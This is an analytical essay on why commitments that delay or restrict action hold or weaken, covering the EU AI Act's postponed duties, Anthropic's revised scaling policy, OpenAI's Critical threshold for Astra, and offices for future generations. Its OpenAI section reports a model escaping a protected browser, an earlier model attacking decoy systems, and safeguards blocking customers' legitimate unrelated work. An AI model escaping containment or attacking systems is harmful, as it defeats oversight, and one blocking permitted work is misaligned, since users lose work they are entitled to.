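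A late start can also make a step seem unimportant. Reiff, Dai and colleagues (2023) explain that policymakers often invite people to commit to a future step because the immediate burden would deter them. But in their experiments, people offered a choice between starting now and starting later tended to infer that the matter was not urgent. Companies might draw the same conclusion from an AI law that takes effect in three years and delay preparing for it.

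### When the start date arrives

Like the savings plan, a law with a delayed start takes effect unless someone intervenes. But the people it will burden have time to organise, and one vote can release all of them. The American health-care law of 2010 included a tax on expensive employer health plans, to begin in 2018. Employers and unions opposed it. Congress postponed the tax twice, first to 2020 and then to 2022, and repealed it in 2019 before anyone had paid it.

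Other delayed burdens have survived. In 1983 Congress raised the age for a full Social Security pension from 65 to 67, beginning with people who would turn 62 in 2000. The age rose mostly by two months per birth year, so no single date affected everyone. Cancelling the increase would also have worsened the system's finances and forced Congress to find the money elsewhere.

An institution may postpone a rule because it has learned something new or because the burden of complying is getting close. If it has learned something, it should be able to name a fact it did not have when it made the rule, and the delay should last about as long as that fact requires. If the approaching burden is the real reason, the institution will probably postpone again when the new date gets close. Postponing just before a rule takes effect is weak evidence of this by itself, because that is also when people examine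 the rule's details most closely.

### Europe's high-risk duties

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains. Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, were to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The date for AI built into products such as medical devices moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

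According to Pinsent Masons, the stated purpose of the delay was to give policymakers time to produce the standards, tools and guidelines that companies would need to comply. This reason is partly based on new information, because legislators could not have known when they passed the Act that European standards bodies would miss their original target of April 2025. Without standards, a hospital or a bank might have spent heavily on controls that it would later have to replace.

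But CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* reports that the European Commission also wanted to cut compliance costs and encourage innovation. Those costs were no surprise. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause, and a Commission spokesman ruled it out. The Commission proposed the delay four months later. The standards were already late in July, so their lateness does not fully explain why the Commission changed its mind. More than 120 civil-society groups opposed the wider package of changes, which they considered the largest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history.

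The Commission first proposed starting the duties once standards and other support were ready, by the 2027 and 2028 dates at the latest. This would have tied the length of the delay to the time needed to prepare that support. The final law instead sets fixed dates, which are easier for companies to plan around but give the standards bodies less reason to hurry. If the EU postpones the duties again after the standards are finished, the approaching cost of compliance will explain the delay much better than missing information.

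The EU kept other parts of the Act in force. Its first bans had applied since February 2025 and its duties for developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the amendment added new bans. For loss of control and large-scale misuse, the duties on general-purpose models matter more than those on hiring software. But the postponed rules also cover critical infrastructure, where experts expect some of the earliest serious accidents.

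Illinois will require AI audits starting in 2028, so legislators there have not yet faced the same test. Auditors will need agreed methods by then, and companies could cite any gaps in those methods as a reason for delay. Even if Illinois keeps the requirement, it could be overridden if Congress adopts the White House's proposal to override state AI laws.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A commitment tied to a fixed date is awkward for advanced AI because nobody knows when the danger will arrive. An if-then commitment instead takes effect when a model reaches a certain ability. Anthropic adopted one in its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. For example, if a model could significantly help someone make biological weapons, the company would have to protect it better against misuse and theft.

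In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If it could not yet secure a model at the required level, it would pause training any model at least as capable. A footnote weakened the promise by allowing that Anthropic might lower its requirements if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without similar safeguards. If it did so, it would admit the overall risk and urge the American government to regulate.

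The policy did lead Anthropic to act. In May 2025 the company activated its third level of safeguards, including filters that block dangerous requests about weapons. Holden Karnofsky, a former Open Philanthropy funder who moved to Anthropic and led the rewriting of its policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company would not have made its models so resistant to misuse without something like the policy. Critics had already complained, as in the post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, that the company was loosening its rules as the threshold approached. In May 2025, for example, it excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from what its security had to prevent.

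On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which kept the existing safeguards but no longer promised a pause. Stronger measures for later models became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had been slow to act on safety, and one company could not meet the highest requirements alone. It cited a RAND report that found security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

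Anthropic learned of the problem with the tests after it wrote the policy. Its models had begun to pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter, and more powerful models were available before such studies finished. When Anthropic wrote the policy, it had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but an ambiguous result was unlikely to do so.

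The footnote had already allowed for competition, but competition mattered more as a possible pause drew closer. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the later thresholds within two years, and meeting the requirements might have meant pausing for years. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming difficult to rule out that its models could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risk from such a model to an acceptable level. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold. Karnofsky had been arguing for changes for about a year, so Anthropic's reasons predated those two weeks.

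Present bias probably doesn't explain this. A company with present bias would keep promising to pause next time, but Anthropic argued that pausing alone was a bad idea. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", according to Futurism. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. Their situation is like that of the two developers who each skip a safety test regardless of what the other does.

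In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund worry that the revised policy makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own rules. But they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would break. They also say the old policy gave the company a reason not to announce that a model had crossed a threshold, because the announcement could force a costly pause.

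Some readers of Karnofsky's post were less forgiving. One objected to distinguishing cautious companies from incautious ones, because a cautious company that moves as fast as its least cautious rival is no longer cautious. This objection is a good reply to the claim that safety-minded developers must stay in the race, but it does not show that a pause by one company would have made the world safer. That depends on whether its rivals would have slowed down too.

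Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, the company will delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong case that the risk is contained. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards and its own are weaker. Both conditions would be rare in a close race, and a single competitor without strong safeguards would rule out the second. Anthropic says it remains free to pause in other circumstances, and it suspended some work after that summer's incidents. It must also publish regular reports on its models' risks, but in most cases it judges those risks itself.

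### OpenAI's Critical threshold

Under a similar rule in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "Critical" level of risk needs sufficient safeguards during development, even if the company has no plans to release it. When OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level for cyberattacks, it explained that a model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal.

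On 1 September 2026 OpenAI decided that Astra did. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had broken out of a well-protected browser and taken full control of an operating system by combining flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, strengthened its defences, and at first restricted the model's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The safeguards could also interrupt ordinary customers' legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

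By its own account, OpenAI therefore kept its commitment, but the threshold was not the only reason for its caution. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both Astra's possible Critical rating and the attack on Hugging Face. The restrictions on Astra's cyber abilities are better evidence of the threshold's effect than the delays are, because the restrictions addressed the danger the threshold described.

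OpenAI also decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough. It declared Astra Critical and safe to release under its rules in the same announcement. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests in tests designed to get round its restrictions, up from 59% for its predecessor. In another test, the earlier model tried to attack decoy systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. These are large improvements, but about one in twelve disallowed requests still got past Astra's own refusals and had to be stopped by other defences. Outsiders cannot tell from these figures whether OpenAI had prepared well or set a low standard.

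The comparison with Anthropic is uneven because OpenAI's commitment was easier to keep. Testers can run a computer exploit and see whether it works, but nobody can safely test whether a model would help someone release a deadly virus. OpenAI also believed it could meet its requirements in weeks. The Astra decision shows that a company may accept a short delay when a threshold is clear and an incident has just exposed the danger, but not that OpenAI would stop for a year if its safeguards kept failing.

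### Offices for future generations

Some governments have tried to protect future generations by appointing someone to represent them. An office of this kind can respond to harms that legislators did not foresee, which a law with a fixed list of duties cannot do. But the people it represents do not exist yet, so they cannot vote to defend it when a minister objects to its work.

A 2015 Welsh law requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions and created a Future Generations Commissioner. The commissioner serves for seven years and can review a public body's work and make recommendations that the body must answer publicly, but cannot overrule it. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a new motorway near Newport, and the Welsh government cancelled it in 2019. It is hard to tell how much she influenced the decision, because the expected cost of more than £1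 billion and damage to protected wetlands were also reasons to cancel the road. *No time to lose* (2025), a report by Audit Wales, concluded that the law was not producing the widespread change it was meant to produce.

Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. Its 17 members, all sitting legislators, study long-term questions and respond to a government report on the future in each parliamentary term. In *Encouraging a longer time horizon* (2020), Vesa Koskimaa and Tapio Raunio found that the committee had little direct influence on legislation. That may help explain why it has lasted, since nobody has much reason to abolish a committee that cannot block a bill. It may still change how its members think, and several have later become ministers.

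Hungary gave its office more power. In 2008 its parliament elected a separate ombudsman for future generations, who could investigate environmental harm and challenge official decisions. In 2012, under a new constitution, the government merged Hungary's several ombudsmen into one office, and the defender of future generations became a deputy with fewer staff and much less independence. The government said this simplified the system. Critics saw it as part of a broader weakening of checks on the ruling party, which had won a two-thirds majority in 2010. The change was not a response to new evidence about the interests of future people.

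Israel's parliament had a commissioner for future generations who could ask for time to comment on bills. It did not replace him when his term ended in 2006, partly because some members thought he had too much power. Of the four offices, the advisory ones survived and the ones able to obstruct decisions did not, though four cases are too few to prove a rule. A body meant to delay dangerous AI systems would need the kind of power that drew opposition in Hungary and Israel.

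### What makes a commitment last

The table compares how easily institutions can change these commitments.

| Commitment | Who can change it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk duties | EU legislators | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Illinois audit duty | State legislators, or Congress by overriding state law | Due in 2028 |
| Anthropic's policy | Its board, after consulting an outside trust | No general promise to pause since February |
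| OpenAI's Critical threshold | OpenAI | Applied to Astra, which OpenAI then released with restrictions |
| Welsh commissioner | The Welsh parliament | Advisory |
| Finnish committee | The Finnish parliament | Advisory and permanent |
| Hungarian ombudsman | A two-thirds majority in parliament | Reduced to a deputy since 2012 |

Outside enforcement works better against companies than against the government that provides it. Once the high-risk duties apply, European regulators will be able to fine a company that ignores them, but nobody can fine legislators for postponing them. California's SB 53 provides some outside enforcement against companies by requiring large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and to explain important changes within 30 days. Developers can still weaken a framework, but they must do so openly. Anthropic now keeps a separate framework for its legal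 duties, so its voluntary promises may not have the same legal force.

Publishing the threshold that triggers a commitment, as OpenAI did with its definition of Critical, makes it harder for a company to move that threshold unnoticed. This works best when outsiders can check whether a model has reached it. Anthropic has revised its threshold for automated AI research several times since February, and some of those changes corrected real ambiguities. An independent evaluator could help distinguish such corrections from attempts to avoid keeping the commitment, if the company could not choose an evaluator that relied on it for business.

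Funding matters most for offices, because a government that does not want to abolish one can cut its budget instead. Alaska protects money for the future through its constitution, which since 1976 has required the state to save at least a quarter of its oil and mineral royalties in a fund whose principal legislators cannot spend. Changing this would require voters' approval, and the yearly dividend the fund has paid residents since 1982 gives them a reason to defend it. An AI inspectorate would pay no such dividend, but a law could fund it with a fee on developers instead of an annual grant.

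Reversing a commitment also becomes less attractive once people have done the work it requires. Anthropic kept the safeguards it had already built and dropped its promises about future ones. A company that has paid for required audits has less to gain from repeal of the requirement, and may oppose repeal if it would let a rival avoid the expense. This favours safeguards that impose a small burden soon and increase it in steps, as happened with the American pension age, over rules that impose their full burden on a single distant date.

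But a commitment that is hard to reverse can preserve a mistake. Karnofsky questions how much effort Anthropic's old rules directed towards protecting its models from theft, because other security work might have done more good. Legislators could allow for such mistakes by having a duty start on time unless an independent body finds that a named requirement, such as a technical standard, is missing. Any delay would end automatically after six months unless that body renewed it. Legislators could still repeal the whole arrangement, but they could no longer blame missing standards for a delay they wanted for another reason.
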